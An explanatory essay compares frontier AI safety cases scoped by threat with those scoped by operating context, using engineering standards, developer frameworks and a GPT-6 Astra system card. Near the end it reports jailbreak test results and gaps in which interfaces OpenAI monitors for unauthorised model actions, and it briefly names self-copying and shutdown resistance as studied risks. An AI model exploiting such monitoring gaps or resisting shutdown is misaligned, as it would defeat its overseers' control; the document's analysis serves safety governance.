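# Frontier AI safety cases scoped by threat or by operating context

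## What is a safety case, and what does its scope fix?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Usually the organisation that builds or runs the system writes it, someone else reviews it, and a regulator, customer or board decides whether the system may go into service. The UK nuclear industry adopted the practice in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil and gas and the railways followed, as did high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017 (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, 2025). The reasoning was that a regulator can set the goal, but the company knows its own system best and should have to show how it meets that goal. There is still little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, and Habli and colleagues concede that industries have adopted them mostly because they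 look sensible.

In the last few years, researchers and companies have adopted safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and have changed their scope, meaning the conditions and harms a case is meant to cover. Safety engineers write a case for one use in one setting, while frontier developers mostly write theirs about one kind of catastrophe, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and intend it to hold wherever people use the model. An important question is whether the newer kind of case gives a reviewer what the older kind does.

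### The basic terms

Suppose a developer offers a general-purpose model as a chat service to anyone with a free account. A hospital also buys access to the model and builds it into a tool that drafts discharge letters, which tell the patient and the family doctor what happened on the ward and which drugs the patient should take from now on. The hospital is a deployer, meaning an organisation that builds a general-purpose model into a product or service, or uses it in its own work.

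A hazard is a potential source of harm. A draft letter with the wrong dose of a blood thinner is a hazard, and a bleed caused by taking that dose is the harm. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. These meanings are close to those in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, Issue 8, 2023). In that standard, "safe" means free from unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm, so a safe system may still sometimes hurt someone.

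In frontier AI, a threat model describes who or what could cause a given severe harm with a model, and by which steps. For example, it might describe a person with some laboratory training who asks the model for help at each stage of making a pathogen. The analyst starts from the harm and works back to the model, whereas an engineer looking for hazards starts from the system in its setting and works out what might go wrong there.

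The two fields also use the same words differently. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) warn that "safety", "hazard" and "risk" mean different things in different communities. Critical-systems engineers classically use "safety" for the harm a system may do to its environment and "security" for the harm the environment may do to the system. AI researchers tend to put a wide range of harms under "safety".

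Many authors write safety cases in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE) notation. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines its three parts. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of a particular object. Evidence is an artefact, such as a set of test results, that establishes facts people can trust. An argument is the rule that explains why those facts support the claim. A large claim breaks down into smaller ones, each with its own support.

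Suppose the hospital claims that the doctor who signs a letter will catch a wrong dose in the draft. As evidence, it plants errors in 200 drafts and counts how many doctors catch. The hospital then has to explain why a tired doctor on a night shift, who doesn't know that anyone is counting, would do as well. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) treats this reasoning from evidence to claim as what distinguishes a safety case from a collection of relevant information or a checklist of good practices that the developer followed.

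### What the top-level claim has to pin down

The top-level claim in a safety case is the one the decision-maker is supposed to accept. The main international standard on the form of safety cases is ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026-2, *Systems and software engineering* (2022). It covers assurance cases, the wider family that includes safety cases, and its definition requires a convincing and sound argument that rests on tangible evidence and supports its claim "under a given context". The standard leaves the choice of top-level claim to stakeholders, an approving authority, or developers acting for their own reasons, so the claim may concern a single catastrophe. Under the standard, the case should still address how the system interacts with its intended environment of use, and someone should maintain the case as that environment or the use changes.

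The first edition, which the 2022 text replaced, was blunter about form. Under IEEE's *Adoption of ISO/IEC 15026-2:2011* (2011), a claim had to be a true-false statement with three kinds of limit attached: on the value of the property in question, on the uncertainty about that value, and on the conditions under which the claim applies. The writer also had to justify the choice of top-level claim. (The 2022 edition refers the reader to Part 1 of the series for what a claim is, but its examples still carry limits, for instance that a specific hazard has a probability of less than one in a thousand of occurring in a year.)

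A further rule from 2011 required the material supporting a claim, taken together, to cover all the conditions to which the claim applies. If the hospital ran its planted-error trial only on the day shift in cardiology, the trial alone cannot support a claim about every ward at every hour. Likewise, a claim about every use of a model needs support that covers every use. No developer can test every use, so the claim also needs an argument that the results from tested settings apply to untested ones.

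Writers on AI safety cases often cite the definition in Defence Standard 00-056, where a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that must be compelling, comprehensible and valid, and must show that the system is "safe for a given application in a given environment". The wording varies, but every version ties the case to both a use and a setting. Habli and colleagues quote it as "a specific application in a specific operating environment", and the Ministry of Defence's online glossary entry, *Safety Case*, has "a given operating environment", from Issue 6. In the 2023 text, the Ministry of Defence also requires a contractor to define the system and its application, including its boundaries, its environment and any known systems it will connect to or interact with. "Operating context" is a convenient name for the use, the users, the surroundings, the connected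 systems and the human oversight together. In some industries, engineers write these conditions down as an operational design domain, which specifies where a system is designed to work properly.

A safety case is tied to a setting because, as Bloomfield and Rushby argue, the hazards are all in the environment, so it makes no sense to talk about a system's safety without specifying one. The Ministry of Defence also warns that a normal function that contributes to no hazard in one context can lead to hazardous behaviour in another. For example, a model's habit of smoothing over gaps in its source text is convenient in a holiday itinerary but dangerous in a list of drugs.

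Frontier AI authors also use the word "context", but more broadly. Buhl and colleagues list scope as one of the four components of a safety case, with objectives, arguments and evidence, and by operational context they mean roughly the setting in which people use the model. This need not be a single use, and they say that for frontier AI it will often be a widespread deployment in which many users do open-ended things. In their sketch of such a case, anyone with a free online account can use the model, and an AI assistant monitors activity and flags suspected violations of the usage policy to staff. The case allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompting and from scaffolding (software built around a model to extend what it can do), and for some further training. It expires once the model has used up these allowances, and the developer must then prepare a new one.

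A scope like that specifies who can access the model, with which safeguards and until when, but not what anyone does with it. Habli and colleagues, writing about the same body of work, describe its approach as capability-based and "in isolation of a specific deployment environment". Both descriptions are fair, and the difference between them is a large part of the disagreement about scope.

### Two scopes on one grid

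The grid below is an original illustration, not taken from any of the works named so far. Its rows are kinds of harm and its columns are operating contexts. Each cell represents one kind of harm arising through the model in one context, and its entry shows which of two top-level claims, stated later, covers it.

| Kind of harm | Public chat service | Hospital tool for discharge letters | Other firms' products |
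| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Help with a biological weapon | Threat-scoped | Both | Threat-scoped |
| A wrong dose that a patient takes | Neither | Context-scoped | Neither |
| Health details that reach the wrong person | Neither | Context-scoped | Neither |
| Encouragement of self-harm | Neither | Context-scoped | Neither |

A context-scoped safety case addresses every harm relevant in one operating context, whereas a threat-scoped case addresses one threat across all contexts.

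In symbols, let *r*(*h*, *c*) be the probability, over a year, that harm *h* comes about through the model in context *c*. A context-scoped claim is that, for a fixed *c*, *r*(*h*, *c*) is acceptably low for each relevant *h*. The acceptable level may differ between harms, since some are worse than others. A threat-scoped claim is that, for a fixed *h*, *r*(*h*, *c*) is acceptably low across all *c*.

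A limit "across all" contexts could apply to their total or to each context separately. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the limit applies to everything the system might cause in its deployment, so it caps the total for the row. If that total is under the limit, every cell in the row is too. But the total can exceed the limit even when every cell is under it, since a thousand contexts that are each just under the limit could together come to nearly a thousand times the limit.

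A threat-scoped top-level claim for the example might read:

> As long as the developer offers version 1 of the model with its current safeguards, the annual probability that the model's help leads to a biological attack that kills 1,000 or more people stays below one in ten million, regardless of who uses the model or in which product.

The numbers come from Buhl and colleagues, whose sketch defines unacceptable risk as a probability of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event with at least 1,000 fatalities. The version here narrows theirs from events of any kind to biological attacks. They offer the sketch as an illustration and do not claim that a case built on it would be sound. Developers' frameworks, the published policies that state which dangerous abilities they test for, are a better guide to what companies commit to in practice.

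A context-scoped claim for the hospital might read:

> The hospital acceptably controls every relevant hazard when doctors on the adult wards use version 1 of the model, through its own tool, to draft discharge letters, and a doctor checks and signs each letter before it is sent.

Neither claim would pass the 2011 rules, because neither puts a limit on its uncertainty. A reviewer would want to know how confident the developer is in "one in ten million", a figure no test can measure directly. The hospital's "acceptable" is undefined until someone sets a target for each hazard. ISO/IEC/IEEE gives such tolerability targets as an example of what a claim's stated context can define.

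The work also differs. The developer has to understand only one harm but must account for an open-ended list of settings. The hospital can inspect its single setting, but it must persuade a reviewer that its list of hazards is complete. Where the two scopes overlap, the hospital's argument can be short. Only ward doctors can open the tool, which takes in a patient record and returns a letter, so a few lines may be enough to address the risk of biological weapons. The hospital can address self-harm almost as briefly because no patient talks to the model.

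Six of the twelve cells fall under neither claim. The count matters little because it depends on which harms and products the table lists. But each new kind of harm adds a row that is covered only in the hospital column, and each new product adds a column that is covered only in the top row.

Neither the hospital's claim nor the developer's covers wrong doses, leaked health details or encouragement of self-harm in the public chat service or in other firms' products, such as an insurer's claims assistant or a companion app. The developer may well test for some of these harms and train the model to avoid them, but neither claim commits anyone to arguing that the result is safe enough. For example, a patient could go home with a correct letter, paste it into the public chat service, ask whether to double up after a missed dose, and get a wrong answer. Neither claim would cover that answer, because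 the hospital's ends when the doctor signs the letter and the developer's is about biological attacks.

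## Why do safety engineers ask for a defined operating environment?

Defining the operating environment in a safety case lets analysts find the hazards and work out how far they need to reduce each risk. It also shows testers which conditions to reproduce and reviewers where the safety claim stops holding, and it lets the organisations involved agree who has to keep the claim's assumptions true.

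### One robot in two workplaces

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot that could work in a care home or a factory. In the care home it may have to work very close to frail people who move unpredictably, so the controls include a limit on its contact force. In the factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they start work and switch it back on from a safe distance. The robot is the same in both places, so an engineer who studied only its design could not tell which controls it needs.

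The setting matters just as much when a single part breaks. Osborne and Hawkins, in *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, consider a driverless shuttle running between an airport terminal and its car parks. Suppose its front-mounted lidar, which measures distance with laser light, fails. To work out what could happen next, an analyst has to know what the shuttle will be doing, what it will meet on the way, and which situations will arise, such as a junction with other vehicles or a pedestrian crossing. The failure may matter little while the shuttle is parked at the terminal but a great deal as it approaches the crossing.

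Aviation offers some evidence that safety depends heavily on this early analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby trace accidents of modern aircraft to requirements that didn't address every hazard, sometimes because the environment was poorly described. According to them, none came from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. Their example is the two Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, whose designers had not addressed the hazard of a single faulty sensor.

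The environment also has to be wide enough to include the organisations around the machine and the people who directly use it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that system failures often result from leaving those organisations out. They cite Jatho and colleagues, who applied this wider analysis to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and a face recognition system for criminal justice, and found previously unrecognised social and organisational hazards in both.

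### How much risk reduction is enough?

Once analysts have found a hazard, they have to decide how reliable the protection against it must be. That depends on how severe the harm would be, how often people are in a position where the hazard could hurt them (exposure), and how likely someone is to avoid the harm once things start to go wrong (controllability). Carmakers that follow ISO 26262, their industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, rate each hazardous event on all three.

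Suppose the humanoid robot's arm occasionally swings too hard. Let *f* be the number of such swings in a year, *e* the fraction of the time that someone is within reach, and *a* the chance that this person avoids the blow. If the arm is no more likely to swing when someone is near, the expected number of injuries a year is

*f* × *e* × (1 − *a*).

Some invented numbers show how much the setting can matter. If a care home resident is within reach half the time and gets out of the way one time in ten, *e* × (1 − *a*) is 0.45. If a factory mechanic is within reach 1% of the time and steps back nine times in ten, it is 0.001. To meet the same injury target, the arm would have to swing 450 times less often in the care home than in the factory. The care home's target should probably be stricter too, since a blow that bruises a mechanic could break a resident's hip.

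Engineers often express the resulting requirement as a safety integrity level, which limits how often a protective function may fail when it is needed. They can't set that level without estimating *e* and *a*, which both depend on the operating environment.

### Writing the environment down

Engineers working on self-driving cars have put a lot of effort into defining operating environments in writing. Their term, operational design domain (ODD), comes from SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels 0 to 5 of driving automation. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) summarises what the 2021 version includes in an ODD: limits on environment, geography and time, and the traffic or road features that must be present or absent. An ODD might, for example, restrict a feature to motorways in daylight, with no snow or roadworks.

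A later standard, ISO 34503, provides a common format for ODDs. Its top-level categories are scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, or roughly the road, the weather and the traffic. According to *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026), the standard covers Levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself only under defined conditions. It requires no ODD for Level 5, because the car's domain is unlimited at that level.

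Engineers still disagree about what an operational design domain (ODD) is. Osborne and Hawkins collected six definitions. Under one, it is everything a vehicle can be exposed to on the road, and under another it is the domain in which the vehicle can operate safely. The second definition already contains the conclusion that the safety analysis is supposed to reach. Heyn et al. (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, also found no common definition. They consider this a problem because developers can guarantee a specific level of safety only in an ODD that they have clearly specified and tested.

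Deciding how much detail to include in a domain description is also hard. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot whose domain description mentions walls and doors. Lidar may not detect translucent ones, so the description has to include what they are made of. Likewise, the description for a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area needs separate entries for children and adults. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations analysts have to consider. Osborne and Hawkins therefore suggest starting with a coarse description and adding detail only when the safety analysis shows it is needed.

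Even a good description of the operating environment is incomplete. Hawkins and colleagues accept that an urban street can produce too many scenarios for anyone to list. They ask developers to leave as few scenarios unidentified as possible, through expert review, simulation and comparison with data from systems in use. They also ask for systems that can cope safely with the unexpected.

### Tests that match the setting

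SACE requires developers to show that their test environment represents the real one well enough. They must also show that the tests cover enough of the domain's features, feature combinations, operating scenarios and rare but dangerous events. Without a written description of the domain, a reviewer would have nothing to compare the tests with.

Hawkins and colleagues mention a medical system that can detect tumours in scans, but only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because of gaps in its training data. Good results on 70-year-olds would support its use on other patients of about that age, but not on a 55-year-old. Testers could measure excellent accuracy for "adults" and still miss the gap, especially if the test patients came from the same hospitals as the training data.

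Even a mathematical proof needs a defined setting. It can establish, without sampling test cases, that a property holds everywhere in a formal model of a system, but the developer still has to show that the model represents the real system and its surroundings well enough.

### Inside and outside the boundary

The SACE guidance, from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, includes reusable patterns for safety arguments. Its top-level claim is that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. This claim splits into two, one about the system inside its defined operating context and one about the system outside it.

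For the inside claim, developers identify the hazardous scenarios and show that they have dealt with each one sufficiently. They also write a "safe operating concept", which sets the requirements and limits that control those hazards, and show that they designed and built the system to satisfy it.

The outside claim has three parts:

- The system recognises when it is leaving its defined domain.
- It follows a strategy that keeps it sufficiently safe while it is outside.
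- It stays safe during every crossing of the boundary, in either direction.

The boundary of an operating environment can be hard to recognise. Hawkins and colleagues describe a farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow. As the temperature drops, rain turns to sleet and then to snow, and the robot can't detect when it should stop. Engineers can build in a margin or measure something related. If a drone can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, they can set a simpler limit of 12 km/h. If a car has a rainfall limit, they can use the sensor that controls its windscreen wipers and treat the switch to rapid wiping as the boundary, because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the limit.

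The right response when a system leaves its defined operating environment depends on how it got there. An underwater vehicle that sinks too deep can rise again, but a car caught in a flash flood can't change the conditions around it. For automated cars, engineers plan a fallback, a manoeuvre that takes the car from its original trip to what *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023) and several standards call a minimal risk condition. Stopping at the side of the road is a typical example.

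Handing control to a person is often a weaker safeguard than it sounds. Hawkins and colleagues report that a driver who takes over from an autonomous car can take around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering, during which a car at 100 km/h travels nearly a kilometre. The driver may also be out of practice, and is likely to get control at a difficult moment.

There will usually be less evidence for the outside claim than for the inside one, since developers can analyse only the outside conditions they think of. But the pattern at least requires them to plan for the system leaving its domain. A case that covered only the inside could be sound and still include no plan for passengers on a flooded road.

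### Who keeps the assumptions true?

In the factory, the robot's manufacturer can build the switch that turns off its autonomy, but only the factory can make sure staff use it before maintenance. Under SACE, developers should record this kind of division of responsibility. In one SACE example, a robot delivers small packages around an office but can't load them, so the safety case relies on a person to load them safely.

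A defined setting also helps reviewers find conditions that each company wrongly assumes another has checked. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) recommends checking whether the manufacturer has considered how customers will actually use the product, and whether each supplier has considered how its component fits into the manufacturer's system. If a supplier tested a camera in daylight and the manufacturer sells the vehicle for night work, each might believe the other had tested the camera in the dark.

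People can also make an assumption false without changing the system. If the hospital with the discharge-letter tool stops requiring a doctor to check each letter, the safety claim for the tool no longer holds. *Assured Autonomy* (2020) recommends openly adapting the safety argument as the context changes.

The people who decide that a risk is acceptable are often not the people who bear it. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where automotive engineers accept a risk that falls on the occupants and other road users. They therefore want developers to document the basis for the decision and explain it to those affected.

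### Khlaaf's proposal for general-purpose models

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposed extending operational design domains (ODDs) from self-driving cars to AI systems in general. She argued that most algorithm audits examine a system's general properties and ignore the conditions in which people will use it. For general-purpose models such as GPT-3 and Claude, she wrote, the lack of an ODD has made risk and safety "intractable" to evaluate, because they have so many applications, each with its own risks.

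Both parts of risk, likelihood and severity, depend on how a model is used. A model that sometimes invents drug names might be safe enough for a novelist but not for a hospital, so an assessor couldn't judge its safety for both uses from a single figure for how often it does this.

Khlaaf's ODD for AI has five categories. The right-hand column below applies them to the hospital's tool, as an original illustration.

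| Category | What it covers | Discharge-letter tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Application | The field and purpose of the system | Human health: letters for patients leaving adult wards |
| Users and agents | Everyone involved, including the people whose data the system uses, and the exact role of any human overseer | Doctors who check and sign; patients whom the letters describe |
| Vector | The part of the system through which harm can arise or spread, such as training data, the model or an interface | The patient record that goes in and the letter that comes out |
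| Protected characteristics | Age, disability, race, language and others | Older patients; patients who read little English |
| Assets | What the organisation has to protect, such as data, equipment, staff and money | Confidential patient records |

The assessor goes through every category, including those that don't look risky, and considers what hazards could arise from their combinations. The assessor then rates each hazard for severity and likelihood. The developer adds protective measures and the assessor rates the hazard again, and they repeat this until no unacceptable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's sample entries, a skin-cancer classifier misses cancers on non-white skin because its training data did not represent those patients properly. She rates the hazard as critical in severity and probable in frequency.

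Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general-purpose model meant for many fields. She argues that the same risk may have different sources and consequences in different fields.

The proposal has two important gaps. First, it gives no method for estimating likelihood, which Khlaaf places outside the paper's scope and calls an open problem for AI. Her categories help an assessor describe the conditions that determine exposure and controllability, but not put numbers on them. Second, her procedure has no equivalent of SACE's separate argument about what happens when a system leaves its safe limits, though she hopes an ODD will help people understand how a system can do so. The paper is a position paper with sample entries, so it doesn't show how a full assessment would work.

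### What if nobody can list the uses?

The obvious objection is that nobody can list every use of a general-purpose model. People keep finding new ones, so a developer who had to assess them all before release would never finish.

Khlaaf answers with the example of aircraft type certification. Aviation authorities approve a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements and have no standard way to assess a "generic" vehicle for every domain. She considers it unproductive and contrary to established safety practice to assume that someone must first evaluate a general-purpose model for "all conceivable tasks". On this view, a hospital can assess its discharge-letter tool even if no one has assessed the same model as a legal adviser or maths tutor.

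Bloomfield and Rushby's account of aviation supports her. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, but it assesses software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. For general-purpose models, they conclude that the companies building applications have to do the early work, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements deal with the hazards. (Engines do have certificates of their own, and some industries assure components before anyone knows their final use.)

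The objection also rests on a stricter standard than safety engineers usually meet. They can't list everything that might happen on an urban street, but they can specify which streets a vehicle may use, in what weather and at what speed. So an ODD for a general-purpose model wouldn't need to list every use, but someone would have to be able to define which uses are permitted and notice when people go outside them.

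The hospital can do that fairly easily, because its tool does one thing. Khlaaf's answer works less well for a public chat service, where users can ask for a recipe, advice about a missed dose of a blood thinner, or help with a pathogen. The developer can publish a list of intended uses, but users don't have to follow it. Khlaaf treats malicious threats as one type of hazard, so an assessment of the chat service could include the pathogen request, but the assessor would still have to choose which other uses to analyse. Under a strict reading of her rule, the developer must either restrict the service to uses that someone has assessed or offer the rest without a safety case.

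## What do frontier developers' safety documents cover?

Frontier developers offer general-purpose models to the public without assessing each use. Their safety arguments are scoped by threat and cover a few kinds of catastrophe. Their frameworks, also called frontier safety policies, set out what a company will do if its model turns out to have one of the dangerous abilities the company tests for. METR, a research non-profit, introduced the idea of these policies in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve of them.

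When a company releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. The company sets a threshold in advance in its safety policy, then explains in the card whether the model reached it and why the company thinks it can release the model. Together, the policy and card come close to a safety case, though few companies call them that.

### OpenAI's three categories

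OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is organised around three kinds of dangerous capability that OpenAI tracks: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research). For each, OpenAI writes a threat model and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm by existing routes, while a Critical capability could open a new route with no ready precedent.

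OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does economic damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A wrong dose in a discharge letter is far below that threshold. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many lesser harms outside this framework.

OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five conditions. The harm must be severe, and there must be a plausible causal path to it. OpenAI must be able to measure the capability that leads to the harm. The harm must be new, meaning nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of about 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement condition can exclude a grave danger because nobody knows how to test for it yet. OpenAI puts some of these dangers, such as a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, in "Research Categories", which it studies without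 setting High and Critical thresholds.

A model reaches the High threshold in biology and chemistry if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the baseline for comparison is someone with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. The threshold doesn't mention products, customers or countries, and the only user it describes is the one in the threat model.

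OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement is an odd exception because it concerns a single workplace, OpenAI's own. A model reaches the threshold if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024.

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests and checks the results against preset scores that serve as warning signs. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders. If the model is below the thresholds, the group can recommend taking no further action, and OpenAI doesn't have to make an argument about where people will use the model. OpenAI relied on this route until 2025 and says its models' own limitations gave it confidence that they were safe to deploy in the tracked areas.

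If the model is above a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which does concern a particular deployment. It lists the ways severe harm could occur in that deployment and matches safeguards to each. It also gives evidence that the safeguards work, estimates the remaining risk and describes any notable limitations. The group then makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee.

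The reviewers have to be satisfied that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework's main text attaches no probability to that phrase. Buhl and colleagues' limit of one in ten million a year would be very hard to verify, but a reviewer would at least know what the developer had claimed.

OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to match Californian and EU law, so its scope comes from legal definitions of catastrophic and systemic risk. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

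### Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels (CCLs). It describes its Frontier Safety Framework as "designed to address risks in proportion to their severity" and says it sharpened its CCL definitions to identify the threats that need the strictest governance (Google DeepMind, 2025). In April 2026 it added another kind of threshold, Tracked Capability Levels, in some domains.

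An earlier version, from February 2025, explains where the levels come from and is quoted at length in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (Collman, Rogero and Brewer). DeepMind identified the main foreseeable paths by which a model could cause severe harm, then defined each level as the minimum capabilities a model would need to do so. General release required a governance body in the company to judge "the safety case regarding each CCL" adequate. This rule scoped safety cases by threat. A model that reached one level in biology and another in cybersecurity needed a safety case for each, regardless of how many products were built on it.

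Collman and colleagues also quote Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of March 2025, which Anthropic has since rewritten. Its capability thresholds covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and autonomous AI research. For a model below a threshold, Anthropic promised "an affirmative case for why the Capability Threshold is sufficiently far away". A model above a threshold needed stricter protections for both deployment and the security of the model.

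That version of the policy also required Anthropic to map its threat models, each a combination of an actor, a route of attack, a bottleneck that the model might remove and a type of harm. Anthropic then had to argue that no unexamined threat model carried substantial risk. Like the hospital, Anthropic had to show that its list was complete, but it had no fixed setting in which to look for threats.

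In its February 2025 framework, Meta first described scenarios for how a threat actor might bring about a particular catastrophe, then identified the capabilities that would enable the actor to do it. OpenAI acknowledges that its five conditions drew partly on Meta's framework.

Collman and colleagues object that all these companies list the dangers they can foresee but never estimate the total risk, including the risk from dangers they have missed. None of the frameworks they reviewed had a process for estimating probabilities. The criticism is partly out of date because the review used early documents, including OpenAI's December 2023 version. DeepMind now describes "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". OpenAI's 2025 version requires an assessment of the remaining risk, but still gives no figure for how much would be too much.

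### GPT-6 Astra and biological weapons

OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* when it released the model on 3 September 2026. Under its thresholds, the company rated Astra High in biology and chemistry, Critical in cybersecurity and below High in self-improvement.

For the High threshold in biology, OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is hands-on laboratory skill, especially working out why an experiment failed. It therefore ran four tests of that skill. The last column below gives Astra's raw score and, in brackets, its score if every refusal counts as a success.

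| Test | Task | Warning level | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | Pick every true statement about a laboratory scenario | 31% | 55.8% (63.1%) |
| ProtocolQA | Explain how to fix an error in a published procedure | 54% | 41.4% (45.4%) |
| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions that need practical experience | 80% | 63.3% (90.0%) |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find and fix errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% (63.5%) |

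OpenAI counts refusals as successes because a model trained to refuse dangerous questions may know the answers. Astra was above the warning level in three of four tests when scored this way, and in two on raw scores. OpenAI also suspects that two of the tests have become too easy to be informative, and says further laboratory studies may change its conclusion. It therefore treats Astra as High to be cautious, but does not claim to have shown that a novice with Astra could make a weapon.

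A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering cycle without human help. OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, and Astra fell short on all of them. In one, it had to predict how well bat coronaviruses would enter cells that carried receptors from different mammals. Its best score was 0.45, below the warning level of 0.75.

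These tests, none of which involves a product or a customer, support a claim about what Astra can do for someone with a given level of skill. OpenAI assumes the worst about that person's intentions. To justify the release, it then has to show that its safeguards would stop such a person.

On that point, the card includes some outside evidence from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, which tested Astra with safeguards on. The model refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. Some of the answers it should have refused to give may still be of little use to an attacker. OpenAI is less worried about single failures because it believes an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps, and would probably run into blocks or a ban along the way. That is plausible, but the 82.9% figure alone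 isn't enough to establish it, because SecureBio's figure covers separate requests and OpenAI's argument is about whole projects.

### GPT-6 Astra and cyberattacks

OpenAI's decision on cybersecurity took less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical capability in Astra. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026), and it began the release two days later.

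A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws and develop working exploits for them "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

OpenAI's experts gave Astra a browser and an operating-system kernel to attack, and supervised without offering ideas. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

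Irregular, an outside security company, got more mixed results. In its main set of challenges, Astra solved 86 of 226, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", but outside readers can't easily check because OpenAI withheld the names and settings of its targets to avoid helping attackers. OpenAI still made the cautious choice to give Astra the higher rating.

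In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In the summer of 2026, however, it paused only some training, for two weeks, after an incident in July (described below), then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. In mid-August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on the planned revision, but the September card's wording for the Critical threshold is still nearly the same as the 2025 framework's.

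OpenAI's top-level claim for the release is that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". The public card summarises an internal Safeguards Report and leaves out details that might help attackers. The argument covers two routes to a cyber catastrophe: a malicious user exploits the model, or the model takes harmful actions nobody authorised. For the first, OpenAI worked from scenarios such as disruption of critical infrastructure and a multibillion-dollar attack on the financial system.

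Much of the evidence comes from tests using jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and OpenAI added protections against them. It expects some jailbreaks will always exist, so it aims to make them slow and expensive to find.

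### Where operating context comes back in

OpenAI gave different users different access to Astra. At first, only a small group of alpha testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI planned to extend this access later to security professionals through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people whose identity or employer it has checked.

OpenAI reports how much the access tier changes what Astra will do. When testers asked for a small working exploit to prove that a flaw was real, Astra completed 2.4% of the tasks with standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue access. For simulated attacks like those companies commission to test their own defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. A safety claim about "Astra" that didn't specify the access tier would therefore be hard to interpret.

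The safeguards also depend on the account and the interface. OpenAI applies a stricter refusal policy to accounts it considers high-risk. It monitors Astra for unauthorised actions in ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and the Responses API, one of its programming interfaces, but not in the older Chat Completions API, where the model can't reason and use tools at the same time. Some Responses API requests carry no record linking them to earlier ones, so the monitor can't combine them into a single history or automatically pause the conversation.

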